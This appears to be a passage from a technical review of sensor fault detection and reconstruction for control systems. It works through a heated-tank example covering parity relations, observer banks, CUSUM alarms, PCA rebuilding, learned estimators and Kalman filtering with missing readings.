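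The budget also doesn't match typical faults, because it allows a small error in every reading, whereas a typical fault causes a large error in one. If the tank's policy is u = −k1y1 − k2y2, the largest change the budget allows in its action is (k1 + k2)ε. Shifting weight from one thermometer to the other leaves the penalty the same, so the penalty doesn't encourage the policy to spread its reliance across instruments.

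The persistence of an error matters less here than in policy smoothing, because the budget renews at every step and the adversary can maintain an error for any number of steps.

Raising the budget to 2 degrees would not solve the problem. If all readings can be wrong by that much in the same direction, there is no correct reading to compare them with, and the policy has to stop reacting. The next table compares this case with a 2-degree bias on either thermometer, but not both. In both cases the bias is constant and the policy is a linear rule without memory, with gains chosen to minimise the mean squared deviation in the worse case.

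| Bias the designer plans for | Gains on sensors 1 and 2 | Normal operation | 2-degree bias on sensor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0 | 0.79 | 4.03 |
| 2 degrees on every sensor | 0.09, 0 | 2.21 | 3.11 |
| 2 degrees on one sensor | 0.28, 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.67 |

Planning for a fault on one sensor gives much better control in both conditions. Training with large attack budgets has a similar difficulty. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that errors compound from step to step, so an attack that is too strong can make the task unsolvable and leave the controller nothing to learn from. An attack that is too weak adds little robustness.

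Training on small worst-case errors can make a network more tolerant of larger ordinary faults. In Brandt and colleagues' virtual-sensor benchmark, adversarial training did this for the transformer but made it less accurate on clean data. One likely reason for the added tolerance is that a network trained to change its output little for small errors often changes it less for large ones too. The benefit may be smaller in a control loop, since lowering the tank's gain helped only a little against a lasting bias.

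## Detecting sensor faults by comparing readings with a model

All the training methods so far require the policy to cope with unidentified false readings. From the 1970s onwards, control engineers developed another approach, which checks each reading before the controller uses it. A duplicate instrument can provide the check, but it adds cost, weight and maintenance. *Analytical redundancy* instead uses the other measurements and a model of the plant.

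*Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (Chow, 1980) divides fault detection into two stages. The first computes residuals, the differences between readings and predictions, which stay near zero while everything works and shift when something fails. The second decides whether a shift is large enough to count as a fault.

### Parity relations

A *parity relation* is an equation that the readings and control actions satisfy in normal operation, whatever the state of the plant. To find one, write the readings in terms of the state and combine them so that the state cancels. Without noise, the tank's four readings over two steps depend on a single unknown, x(t):

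y1(t) = x(t)
y2(t) = x(t)
y1(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t)
y2(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t)

Eliminating the one unknown from the four equations leaves three independent relations. One is the difference check, y1(t) − y2(t) = 0, and the other two are self-checks, y1(t+1) − 0.9y1(t) − u(t) = 0 and the same equation for sensor 2. The left-hand sides are the residuals, which vary around zero when there is noise. The table shows how far each residual shifts when a sensor is biased by 2 degrees, or when the heater adds 2 degrees per step more than the controller commanded.

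| Residual | Standard deviation, healthy | Sensor 1 reads 2 high | Sensor 2 reads 2 low | Heater adds 2 too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference check | 1.02 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Self-check, sensor 1 | 0.91 | 2, then 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-check, sensor 2 | 1.60 | 0 | −2, then −0.2 | 2 |

The self-checks respond strongly only to the first biased reading. After that, both y1(t+1) and y1(t) contain the bias, and nine tenths of it cancels. Chow describes the same effect with a vehicle's velocity sensor and accelerometer. The change in velocity over one step should equal the acceleration times the step length, so a constant bias in the velocity sensor shows up for one step and then cancels completely.

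### Detecting a fault and isolating it

A fault is *detectable* if it shifts at least one residual. This is possible only if neither a change in the plant's true state nor an ordinary disturbance could alter the readings in the same way. Two faults are *isolable* if their effects on the residuals differ, for example because one shifts a residual that the other leaves at zero. Engineers often list which fault affects which residual in a table called a *fault signature matrix*.

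The three faults in the tank have different signatures, so they could be told apart if there were no noise. In practice, the difference check cannot separate the two sensor faults, because it shifts by 2 degrees whether sensor 1 reads high or sensor 2 reads low. After the first biased reading, the main clue is a shift of 0.2 in a self-check. The self-check has a standard deviation of 0.91, so it must be averaged over about 170 steps before the shift reaches three standard deviations of the average.

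Even this clue is reliable only if the disturbances average zero. Suppose sensor 2 reads 2 degrees low while warmer inflow adds 0.2 degrees to the tank at every step. All three residuals then have the same long-run averages as when sensor 1 reads 2 degrees high. Telling these two cases apart requires a third independent source of information, either another thermometer or a more reliable physical relation.

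This problem led NASA to fund work on its F-8 research aircraft. In *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification*, Deckert, Desai and colleagues (1978) noted that when one of three identical sensors fails, comparing the remaining two cannot reveal which of them fails next. They kept only two sensors of each type and identified the faulty one by checking both against physically related readings from other instruments. For example, the rate of turn that a gyro measures should match the change in the aircraft's measured attitude. They also ran these checks at regular intervals even when the two sensors agreed, because heat, for instance, can shift both by the same amount.

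Adding residuals can separate faults that a smaller set cannot. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020) gives an example with one input and two sensors. One residual responds to faults in sensor 1 or the input, and another to faults in sensor 2 or the input. These two residuals separate the sensor faults from each other, but an alarm from either might still come from an input fault, so a third residual is needed to tell them apart.

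Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, describes a real device, an electric motor that moves the cabin-pressure valve of a passenger aircraft. One residual is

voltage − resistance × current − magnetic constant × speed

One residual doesn't use the valve's position sensor, and others leave out the voltage or the current, so the pattern of shifts in the residuals helps to identify the faulty sensor. A change in the motor's resistance and an offset in the voltage reading still produced almost the same pattern. Isermann's group could distinguish ten faults after adding running estimates of the motor's properties.

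This method cannot always separate every fault. *Robust Fault Diagnosis for Pipelines* (2014) uses the flow into a pipeline minus the flow out as one residual, which shifts when the pipe leaks or a flowmeter is faulty. A second residual, which assumes steady flow, shifts in four of the five fault scenarios considered. Even with a third residual, only leaks and flowmeter faults could be isolated, and only if one fault occurred at a time.

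### Observers and banks of observers

An *observer* is a model that runs alongside the plant and uses the readings to correct its estimate of the state. The Kalman filter is an observer that chooses the size of the correction from the noise variances. For the tank, a filter that reads only sensor 2 works as follows:

prediction = 0.9 × last estimate + u
new estimate = prediction + 0.546 × (y2 − prediction)

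The filter's estimate has an error variance of 0.546. Subtracting it from the reading of sensor 1 gives a residual with variance 0.546 + 0.04 = 0.586 and a standard deviation of 0.77. The 2-degree bias is 2.61 standard deviations of this residual, compared with 1.96 for the difference between the raw readings. The bias is easier to detect in the residual because the model lets the filter use earlier readings of sensor 2 and the known control actions.

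Fault detection depends on which sensors the observer reads. If a filter uses sensor 1's readings to check sensor 1, the bias shifts the residual by 2 degrees at first but by only 0.21 in the long run, because the filter's estimate moves toward the false temperature. A model that is never corrected with readings avoids this, but its errors accumulate. If it started from a good reading, its residual would keep the full 2-degree shift, but the standard deviation would grow to 2 degrees. Chow makes the same comparison for the velocity sensor and notes that engineers can restart the uncorrected prediction periodically to limit accumulated noise.

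A common solution is a *bank of observers*, each of which reads every sensor except the one it checks. Isermann attributes this design to Frank, who published it in 1987. With two thermometers, the bank detects a fault but can hardly tell which sensor is faulty, because different faults can shift the residuals by similar amounts. If sensor 1 reads 2 degrees high, the residuals for sensors 1 and 2 shift by 2.00 and −1.99. If sensor 2 reads 2 degrees low, they shift by 1.85 and −2.00.

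Adding a third thermometer with the same noise as sensor 2 distinguishes these cases. The table gives the long-run shift of each residual, and each column heading gives that residual's standard deviation when there is no fault.

| Fault | Sensor 1 against the others (0.61) | Sensor 2 against the others (1.02) | Sensor 3 against the others (1.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 reads 2 high | 2.00 | −1.91 | −1.91 |
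| Sensor 2 reads 2 low | 0.95 | −2.00 | 0.08 |
| Sensor 3 reads 2 low | 0.95 | 0.08 | −2.00 |

A bias on sensor 1 shifts all three residuals, because the observers for sensors 2 and 3 both rely mainly on sensor 1. The pattern of all three residuals is therefore a better guide than the largest one alone, which could mislead the operator.

### Detection delay and false alarms

A simple alarm compares each residual with a threshold. With a threshold of three standard deviations, or 3.06 degrees for the difference check, healthy thermometers cause a false alarm about once in 370 steps. When a thermometer has a 2-degree bias, the residual exceeds the threshold in only 15% of samples, so the alarm takes about seven steps on average to detect the fault. Using the residual from the Kalman filter raises this rate from 15% to 35%.

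A lower threshold detects faults faster but causes more false alarms. One false alarm every 370 steps, or about every six hours at one reading per minute, would be too many in a plant with hundreds of instruments. A threshold of four standard deviations reduces false alarms to one every 11 days but increases the average detection delay to 48 minutes.

Averaging several readings makes this trade-off easier. The average of 16 independent differences has a standard deviation of 0.25 degrees, so the bias is 7.8 standard deviations. It takes 16 steps for the average to contain only faulty readings, but the alarm usually trips after about six, when the average passes the lower threshold that averaging allows. The Kalman residual loses its advantage because its errors at successive steps are correlated, so the bias is only 7.1 standard deviations after averaging 16 of them.

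An accumulation test such as the *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) has no fixed window. At each step a running total S changes to

S = max(0, S + r/1.02 − 1)

where r is the difference y1 − y2. While the sensors work, the −1 keeps pulling the total back towards zero. Under the bias the average of r/1.02 is 1.96, so the total rises by about 1 per step. A second total does the same for negative differences. An alarm at S = 2.52 has the same false-alarm rate as the three-deviation threshold but detects the bias in about half the time.

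| Alarm rule for y1 − y2 | Average steps between false alarms | Average steps to detect the 2-degree bias |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 2 standard deviations | 22 | 2 |
| One reading above 3 standard deviations | 370 | 7 |
| One reading above 4 standard deviations | 15,800 | 48 |
| CUSUM with a limit of 2.52 | 370 | 3 |

The aircraft software used both approaches. *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis* (Deckert, 1983) describes the version that NASA flew, which raised an alarm when a moving average of the difference between two like sensors exceeded a threshold of three quarters of the smallest bias worth catching. The window was long enough that a bias half as large as that smallest bias had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold. This rule would require 56 steps for the tank's thermometers. The aircraft's sensors needed only 2 to 10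 samples, 0.06 seconds apart, because they were much more precise relative to the biases of interest.

To find out which of the two sensors had failed, the software then used a *sequential probability ratio test* on physical relations with other instruments. For each suspect sensor, every new residual Y adds

(μ/σ²) × (μ/2 − Y)

to a score, where μ is the assumed bias and σ² the variance of the noise. For most sensor types, a score below −9.2 meant that the sensor had failed, with a planned error probability of 1 in 10,000. If a residual had the tank's μ = 2 and σ² = 1.04, a real bias would lower the score by 1.92 per step on average and reach the limit in about five steps.

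### Model error

All these error rates assume that the model is exact. Suppose the real tank loses 15% of its deviation per step instead of 10%, and the operator holds it 10 degrees above the old set point. The filter that reads sensor 2 now overestimates the temperature by 0.38 degrees, so the residual for sensor 1 is no longer zero on average, although both thermometers work. With a threshold of three standard deviations, false alarms from single residuals rise from 0.27% to 0.65% of steps. If the detector averages 16 residuals, they rise from 0.27% to about 5%, because averaging reduces the noise but not the model error.

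The difference check avoids this problem because it does not use the factor 0.9. Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, argue that robustness should come from the choice of residuals. In Chow's method, the engineer specifies a range for each uncertain parameter and chooses the coefficients of a relation to minimise its largest mean squared value over these ranges in normal operation. The coefficients on the readings must have a fixed overall size, since otherwise setting them all to zero would be best. The engineer then prefers the relations in which a fault causes the largest shift compared with this worst-case error. These tend to rest on well-known physics, such as the exact relation between acceleration and velocity, rather than on empirical formulas for aerodynamic forces.

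Deckert also allowed for model error in the decision stage by adding a worst-case error E to the test, so that a residual counts as evidence of a fault only if it exceeds μ/2 + E. Large allowances prevent false alarms but delay detection or prevent it. In the tank's version of the test, an allowance of 0.5 degrees doubles the detection time to about ten steps, and with an allowance of 1 degree the score no longer falls on average.

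In the flight tests, a simulated 10% error in the model of the wing's lift sometimes left the software unable to tell which of two angle-of-attack sensors had a false bias, but the software never identified the healthy one as faulty. A bias in one accelerometer took nearly 8 seconds to isolate because the allowance for wind was very cautious.

In steep turns, the software also had trouble isolating some accelerometer biases. Deckert traced this to an error of −0.05 in both Mach meters, which shared pressure openings, so comparing the two meters could not have revealed it. When the engineers removed the suspected error from the recorded data, the software isolated the accelerometer faults well.

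Most of the faults in these flights came from software, but one angle-of-attack sensor actually failed. The test software identified the failure 24 seconds before the aircraft's existing software detected any fault. The test software ran in parallel without influencing the controls, so the flights did not show how the aircraft would have responded to its decisions. Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues note in *Performance Analysis of Fault Detection Systems* that a system with analytical redundancy is harder to certify as safe than one with duplicate components.

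### Learned residual generators

Many plants have no accurate model, but a neural network trained on plant data can predict the sensor readings instead. The designer has to control which sensors feed each network so that a fault can be traced to the sensor that caused it. If one network took input from every sensor, a single fault could shift all its predictions.

*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) uses *structural analysis*, which needs only a list of which variables appear in which equation, not parameter values. An algorithm searches for sets of equations that outnumber their unknowns, because the surplus equation can serve as a check. The order in which the equations must be solved determines the layout of a neural network, which learns their unknown form from data. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based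 Residuals* (2019) describes an earlier version of the approach and notes that the residuals still need statistical tests because of noise and model uncertainty.

*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) puts two neural networks inside an observer, one to estimate faults in actuators, such as heaters and valves, and the other to estimate sensor faults. Training fixes the hidden layers in advance, and only the last layer's weights adapt while the plant runs. The estimates separate the two kinds of fault only if their effects point in sufficiently different directions, so the method still requires isolability. It also assumes that some set of last-layer weights would describe the faults well.

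One reason to keep physical models is that a large fault can push a plant into conditions where a model fitted to data may not predict well, as *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) notes. The paper therefore builds its residuals from a physical model, so that their value directly estimates the size of the fault. The Kalman residual for the tank has this property, since it averages 2 degrees under the 2-degree bias.

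In the tank example, a fitted model can fail even under a moderate fault. Suppose an engineer records the healthy tank under the policy u = −0.9y1 and fits the best linear prediction of y1 from y2. Because the controller keeps the temperature near the set point, the prediction is only 0.44y2. When sensor 1 develops its 2-degree bias, the controller cools the tank until y1 averages 0.2 and y2 averages −1.8. The fitted model then predicts −0.8 for y1, so the residual is 1.0, while the plain difference y1 − y2 is 2. A residual of 1.0 is 1.4 standard deviations, so an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off on only 6% of samples, less than half the rate for the plain difference.

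The first biased reading still stands out, at 2.9 standard deviations, because the tank has not yet cooled. A slow drift would not cause this jump. Fitting the model to data from the uncontrolled tank, whose temperature varies more, increases the lasting shift to 1.8 standard deviations. The training data for a learned residual generator should therefore cover a wider range of conditions than normal operation provides. The same problem can affect principal component analysis, which learns how sensor readings normally vary together.

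## Correlation models that check and rebuild sensor values

Many instruments in a plant measure quantities that rise and fall together, such as the fuel flow and steam flow of a boiler. A correlation model learns these relationships from recorded readings, whereas model-based residuals need an equation for each one. Engineers can then check each sensor against the others and calculate a substitute for a reading that does not fit.

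### Principal component analysis

The usual correlation model is principal component analysis (PCA). The engineer collects readings from a period when everything worked, subtracts each sensor's average, and usually divides by its standard deviation so that degrees and bars become comparable. An algorithm then finds the direction in which the readings vary most, the first principal component. Next it finds the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining variation, and so on. Because the sensors are correlated, a few components hold most of the normal variation, and the engineer discards the rest. If the columns of a matrix P are the components kept, the model's estimate of a set of readings x is

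x̂ = PPᵀx

Suppose the tank has three thermometers whose readings are equal apart from noise. One component is enough to describe them, and it points in the direction where all three readings rise by the same amount. Multiplying by PPᵀ then replaces each reading with the average of the three.

The *squared prediction error* (SPE) is the sum of the squared differences between the readings and their estimates. It rises when the sensors stop agreeing in their usual way. *Hotelling's T-squared* (T²) measures how far the readings have moved within the normal pattern:

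T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + …

Here tᵢ is the coordinate of the readings along component i, and λᵢ is the variance of that coordinate in the healthy data.

The uncontrolled tank's temperature has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and this example ignores sensor noise. If the tank is 6 degrees too warm, the readings relative to the set point are (6, 6, 6). The SPE is 0, and T² is 3² = 9 because the temperature is three standard deviations from the set point. If the tank is at its set point and sensor 1 reads 2 degrees high, the readings are (2, 0, 0). The estimates are all 0.67, so the SPE is 1.33² + 0.67² + 0.67² = 2.67, while T² is only 0.11. A single faulty sensor therefore affects mainly the SPE. However, a high SPE does not prove a sensor fault. Qin and Guiver warn in their patent, *Sensor validation apparatus and method*, that a process upset or a change of operating state can also break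 the usual correlations.

### Rebuilding each sensor in turn

Dunia, Qin and colleagues (1996), in *Identification of faulty sensors using principal component analysis*, find the faulty sensor by supposing that each one in turn has failed. For sensor 1 in the example, they replace the reading of 2 with its estimate, 0.67, then calculate a new estimate from (0.67, 0, 0), and repeat. The values 0.67, 0.22, 0.07 and so on approach 0. The limit can also be calculated directly as

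zᵢ = (sum over j ≠ i of cᵢⱼxⱼ) / (1 − cᵢᵢ)

where cᵢⱼ are the entries of PPᵀ. For the three thermometers, this is the average of the other two readings.

Rebuilding sensor 1 changes the readings to (0, 0, 0) and reduces the SPE from 2.67 to 0. Rebuilding sensor 2 instead changes them to (2, 1, 0) and reduces the SPE only to 2. The *sensor validity index* is the SPE after rebuilding divided by the SPE before, which is 0 for sensor 1 and 0.75 for each of the others. It falls towards 0 for a faulty sensor and stays closer to 1 for healthy ones. The patent *Method and apparatus for detecting and identifying faulty sensors in a process* suggests a cut-off such as 0.5. When a sensor's index falls below the cut-off, the software alerts the operator and sends the rebuilt value to the controller until someone repairs the sensor.

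Blaming the sensor with the largest difference between reading and estimate is simpler, but it can pick the wrong one. Suppose sensor 1 reports three units per degree and the engineer forgets to scale it. If it reads 2 units too high, the differences are 0.36 for sensor 1 and −0.55 for each healthy sensor. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) calls this spread of one fault into other sensors' differences "smearing". Rebuilding still identifies sensor 1, with ratios of 0, 0.55 and 0.55. However, comparing errors after rebuilding guarantees the right choice for a single fault only when the fault is large enough for the normal part of the signal to be negligible.

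Noise also slows identification. If the third thermometer is as noisy as sensor 2, healthy sensors produce an SPE above 2.67 in about one in seven samples. Dunia and colleagues therefore smooth the index over time. They describe the choice of filter as an important tuning decision, because heavier smoothing delays identification. The patent recommends using the SPE to detect a fault and the index only to locate it, since the index fluctuates more in normal operation.

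### Which sensors the model can rebuild

The formula for zᵢ fails when cᵢᵢ = 1, which happens if a sensor is unrelated to the rest and has its own component. The sensor's estimate then always equals its own reading, so the SPE cannot reveal its faults and its value cannot be rebuilt from the other sensors.

Two thermometers are too few for this method, as they were for the bank of observers. If they read 2 and 0, the SPE is 2. Rebuilding sensor 1 gives (0, 0) and rebuilding sensor 2 gives (2, 2), so both ratios are 0 and the method cannot locate the fault.

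A third thermometer solves this only if the engineer keeps one component. With two components, the model treats some of the disagreement between thermometers as normal. Only one relation between the three readings remains, and changing any one reading can satisfy it, so all three ratios are 0. Dunia and Qin (1998), in *A unified geometric approach to process and sensor fault identification and reconstruction*, choose the number of components by the *unreconstructed variance*, the variance of the error in the rebuilt values. They treat process faults the same way. A leak, for example, shifts several readings in a fixed pattern, so the method moves them back along that pattern and checks how much of the error disappears.

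### Several faults at once

The three-thermometer example can also go wrong when more than one sensor fails. The ratios in the table are for sensors 1, 2 and 3 in a tank at its set point.

| Faults | Readings | SPE | Ratios | Result with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 high | (2, 0, 0) | 2.67 | 0, 0.75, 0.75 | Correct |
| Sensor 1 high, sensor 2 low | (2, −2, 0) | 8 | 0.25, 0.25, 1 | Correct |
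| Sensors 1 and 2 high | (2, 2, 0) | 2.67 | 0.75, 0.75, 0 | Blames healthy sensor 3 |
| All three high | (2, 2, 2) | 0 | None | No alarm |

When sensors 1 and 2 are both high, the software would replace the only correct reading with a false 2 degrees.

One alternative is a set of *structured residuals*, each designed to ignore one sensor and respond as strongly as possible to the others. If sensor 1 fails, the residual that ignores it stays low and the rest rise. If every residual rises, the cause is more likely a change in the process. Yoo, Villez and colleagues (2006), in *Sensor validation and reconciliation for a partial nitrification process*, tested this approach on ten variables from a two-litre laboratory reactor in which bacteria turn ammonium into nitrite. They added artificial faults to the oxygen, pH, ammonium or nitrite readings from sample 50 onwards. The method detected a stuck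 pH reading and a drifting oxygen sensor at sample 52, a biased oxygen sensor at 53 and a noisy one at 54. When both the ammonium and nitrite sensors became noisy, one of the two identification indices wrongly identified the nitrate sensor as faulty. An index based on variance identified the correct pair, so the researchers recommend combining indices.

Yoo and colleagues also warn that detection has to be faster than the control loop. Otherwise, the loop passes the sensor's error on to the valves and pumps, which can distort fault identification. This problem does not affect the tank's thermometers. Under u = −0.9y1, a 2-degree bias on sensor 1 produces average readings of (0.2, −1.8, −1.8), which have the same differences between sensors as (2, 0, 0). The SPE therefore still averages 2.67, apart from noise, and rebuilding correctly gives −1.8 for sensor 1. A PCA model of y1 and u alone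 would never detect the bias, because the policy calculates u from the false reading and the two stay perfectly correlated.

### Changing conditions

A correlation that holds at one production rate may not hold at another. Suppose two sensors agree on average in one operating mode and differ by 2 units in another, with noise of 0.3 units on the difference. Limits set at three standard deviations within each mode would allow the difference to vary by 0.9 units from that mode's average. If the engineer pools equal amounts of data from both modes, the limits widen to between −2.1 and 4.1, and a bias of 2 units on the higher sensor usually goes undetected in either mode. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in models of chemical plants and sets a separate threshold for each operating condition.

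PCA as described so far also ignores time. A dynamic version adds past readings and control actions as extra columns in the data. For the tank, it can learn the relation y1(t+1) = 0.9y1(t) + u(t), the self-check from the previous section. The training data must include control actions that don't simply follow y1, because the right-hand side is always zero under the policy u = −0.9y1.

A recursive version updates the averages and correlations as new readings arrive, which helps when the plant changes slowly. But it can also learn a slow sensor fault as normal. If the model's memory is about ten days and a thermometer drifts by 0.05 degrees a day, the model's average lags behind the readings by only about half a degree, however far the drift eventually goes. *Data-Driven Drift Detection in Real Process Tanks* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which incremental PCA, a method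 of this kind, distinguished gradual changes from faults, but only in simulated data.

### Autoencoders and transformers

PCA captures only linear relations. An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses the readings into a shorter list of numbers and estimates the original readings from that list. Training minimises the squared difference between input and output on healthy data, and the same difference then serves as the fault score. If the network has only linear layers, it learns the same subspace as PCA. Engineers can rebuild a suspect reading by the same repeated substitution, but the values may not converge if the network is nonlinear.

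An autoencoder trained only on healthy readings is not trained to correct false ones. Brandt and colleagues instead used fault-based pretraining, in which a transformer learns to recover true values from corrupted inputs. In their 2026 benchmark, it was the best of nine models under bias, stuck values and drift. On the battery data and the three racing datasets, it remained more accurate than always guessing the average under every single-channel fault. On the heart-rate and chemical-plant data, even the mildest fault level made it no more accurate than that guess. Its heart-rate estimates were already poor on clean data, with more than twice the plain transformer's error.

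*A Scalable Multi-Task Model for Virtual Sensors* (2026) proposes one transformer that can predict any chosen sensor from the other signals, instead of a separate model for each. The model also learns which inputs matter for each prediction, which could help an engineer check whether a rebuilt value depends on another suspect sensor. When it predicts several steps ahead, it uses its own earlier predictions as inputs, so an error could carry into later steps.

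More complex models don't always detect more than simpler ones. In a case study of an olefins plant, *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring* (2026) found that the errors of both PCA and an autoencoder rose mainly during major events and changed little during minor instabilities. These were process events rather than sensor faults, but a small sensor bias could be just as hard to detect.

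### Results from real plants

Hansen and colleagues tried to detect drifting sensors in five tanks at three working wastewater plants, using seven to fifteen months of minute-by-minute readings. They applied PCA to the inflow, ammonium, nitrate and oxygen readings. The patterns changed whenever operators altered the control settings. Removing the least important component did not isolate the faults either, because the anomalies appeared in every component.

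The records were also too poor to show which alarms were right. Where calibration logs existed, each tank had only three or four check measurements and one to three calibrations. Operators sometimes changed the control settings instead of calibrating a sensor. Hansen and colleagues stopped labelling the faults by hand and instead compared each day's averages with those of similar days, but concluded that they still could not detect drift well enough.

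Other results on real plants look better, but the tests were easier. Hansen and colleagues describe a study that used PCA with a moving window and reached a performance of 100% or 84%, depending on window length, but they note that its example faults were very large compared with the normal signal. In another study, a neural network predicted ammonium from more than a year of plant data, and the method detected artificial faults added to the readings. Technicians had cleaned those sensors every week, so the network learned from better data than most plants have.

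Newer models show the same gap between simulated and real plants. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) describes a benchmark of 30 anomaly detectors, 26 of them deep networks, on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant and two real pilot plants. Average scores on the pilot plants were far below those usually published for the simulator, and no method was consistently best. In *Application of AI-based techniques for anomaly management in wastewater treatment plants*, Yang, Behzadian and colleagues (2025) found that research has moved from PCA towards autoencoders since about 2021, but that methods from simulation studies are generally not adequate for full-scale plants.

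### Feeding a rebuilt value to a learned controller

A rebuilt value can be right on average and still be noisier than the readings a policy learned from. In the three-thermometer tank, the substitute for sensor 1 is the average of the two noisier sensors. Its noise variance is 0.5, compared with 0.04 for the real sensor. The policy u = −0.9y1, trained on accurate readings, then reacts too strongly to the noise.

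| What the policy receives for sensor 1 | Gain | Mean squared deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy reading | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Reading with a 2-degree bias | 0.9 | 4.03 |
| Rebuilt value | 0.9 | 1.17 |
| Rebuilt value | 0.6 | 1.03 |

Most of the benefit comes from replacing the corrupted or missing reading with the rebuilt value. To get the rest, the policy needs a flag that marks the value as rebuilt, and it needs to sometimes receive such values during training.

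The switch also makes the policy's input jump from an average of 0.2 to a rebuilt −1.8, which changes its output by 1.8 degrees of heating in one step. This correction is right for the tank, but a policy with memory still has the earlier false readings in its hidden state, so the jump resembles a sudden cooling that never happened.

A neural network may also react unpredictably to inputs unlike those in its training. *Detect, Reject, Correct* (2020) tested this with robot policies that insert a peg into a hole using force, image and depth sensors. When one sensor was corrupted, a separate network compensated using the others. Each policy had 50 attempts for each type of corrupted input. Success fell drastically in the version that was not trained to make the compensated representation match the normal one. The versions trained to match did better, although their policies had learned only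 from normal inputs. The repair step can therefore be adapted to the policy without retraining the policy.

*Agent-centric* repair adapts the policy instead. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) trains its controllers on camera images filtered to keep only the task-relevant objects. When the camera input is corrupted, a repair network supplies images of the same kind. On clean images, one controller scored 769 with the filter and 767 without it, so training on processed inputs did not reduce performance in normal operation. A plant version could pass some healthy readings through the PCA model during training, so that the policy learns how rebuilt values behave. PCA rebuilds each value from the other sensors' current readings, whereas the learned imputation that failed on simulated Cassie predicted missing readings from past states.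 PCA's errors therefore do not accumulate in the same way, but they do grow if one of those other sensors also fails.

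## Learned state estimators, Kalman filters and moving-horizon estimation with faulty measurements

Principal component analysis rebuilds a missing value from the other sensors' readings at the same moment. A *state estimator* also uses earlier readings, the controller's past actions and a model of the plant, so it can keep estimating the temperature after every thermometer has stopped reporting. The policy then acts on the estimate instead of the raw readings. How well this works depends on whether the faulty readings are missing or wrong.

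### The Kalman filter and missing readings

The Kalman filter's *predict* step is the calculation that tracked the belief through a gap, with m as the estimated temperature and P as the variance of its error:

m⁻ = 0.9m + u
P⁻ = 0.81P + 0.76

The *update* step corrects the prediction with a reading y whose noise variance is R:

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)
m = m⁻ + K(y − m⁻)
P = (1 − K)P⁻

The *gain* K sets how far the estimate moves towards the reading. With two thermometers, the filter runs the update once for each reading. When a reading is missing, the filter skips that update and keeps the prediction.

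Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, derived this rule by putting a dummy reading in place of the missing one and letting the dummy's noise variance grow to infinity, which shrinks the gain K to zero. They showed that, for a linear plant with Gaussian noise, no estimator that uses the same readings has a lower mean squared error. The rule requires a record of which readings arrived, because without one the filter treats a filled-in value as a fresh reading.

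| Sensors working | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.037 |
| Sensor 1 alone | 0.038 |
| Sensor 2 alone | 0.55 |
| Neither, for 1 step | 0.79 |
| Neither, for 2 steps | 1.40 |
| Neither, for 3 steps | 1.89 |
| Neither, for a long time | 4 |

The gains adjust automatically as sensors drop out. Sensor 2 has a gain of 0.037 when both thermometers are working, and this rises to 0.55 when sensor 1 drops out. A learned policy can also use the variance P as a graded missingness flag, because P measures how uncertain the temperature estimate is. A policy working near a safety limit could learn to keep a wider margin when P is large.

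Some readings, such as laboratory results, arrive late. Suppose both thermometers in the uncontrolled tank have been out for a long time, and the laboratory returns an exact temperature for a sample taken three steps ago. Used correctly, the result reduces the error variance from 4 to 1.87. If the filter treated it as a current reading, the actual error variance would be 2.17, while P would be almost zero. *A Tutorial to Multirate Extended Kalman Filter Design* (2025), written for agricultural biogas plants, gives the correct update, which depends on the correlation between the error in the current estimate and the error in the old predicted reading. This calculation is only approximate for nonlinear plants.

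### How many readings an unstable plant needs

The tank settles by itself, so its error variance never exceeds 4. In an unstable plant, such as a reactor whose heat output rises with temperature, the error keeps growing until a reading arrives. Replace the tank's factor 0.9 with a number a larger than 1, and each missed reading multiplies the error variance by a², apart from the added disturbance. If each reading arrives with probability λ, independently of the others, the chance of missing k in a row is (1 − λ)ᵏ. The average variance therefore contains terms of size ((1 − λ)a²)ᵏ, and these add up to a finite number only if (1 − λ)a² is below 1. The arrival rate must exceed

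λ = 1 − 1/a²

Sinopoli and colleagues found this critical rate for a plant with one state. In their example the factor was −1.25, which gives a critical rate of 0.36. In simulation, the estimation error grew dramatically with λ = 0.3 but not with λ = 0.4. For plants with many states, they could usually give only lower and upper limits for the critical rate. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) later computed the rate itself for a much wider class of linear plants.

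Rare, long outages dominate the average error used to define the critical rate. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the critical rate changes with the measure of error. The average absolute error grows by a factor of 1.25 per missed reading, instead of 1.5625 for the average squared error, so by the same argument it stays finite above an arrival rate of 0.2.

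The assumption of independent losses matters more for a plant, because a broken probe stays broken. A later paper, *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations: Tail Distribution and Critical Value*, analyses readings lost in runs. In the one-state case, the argument above still works if 1 − λ is replaced by the chance that an outage continues for another step. With a = 1.25, that chance must be below 0.64, so outages must last fewer than 2.8 steps on average. If outages last ten steps on average, the average error variance grows without limit, even if the sensor works 99% of the time.

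### How a silent bias reaches the estimate

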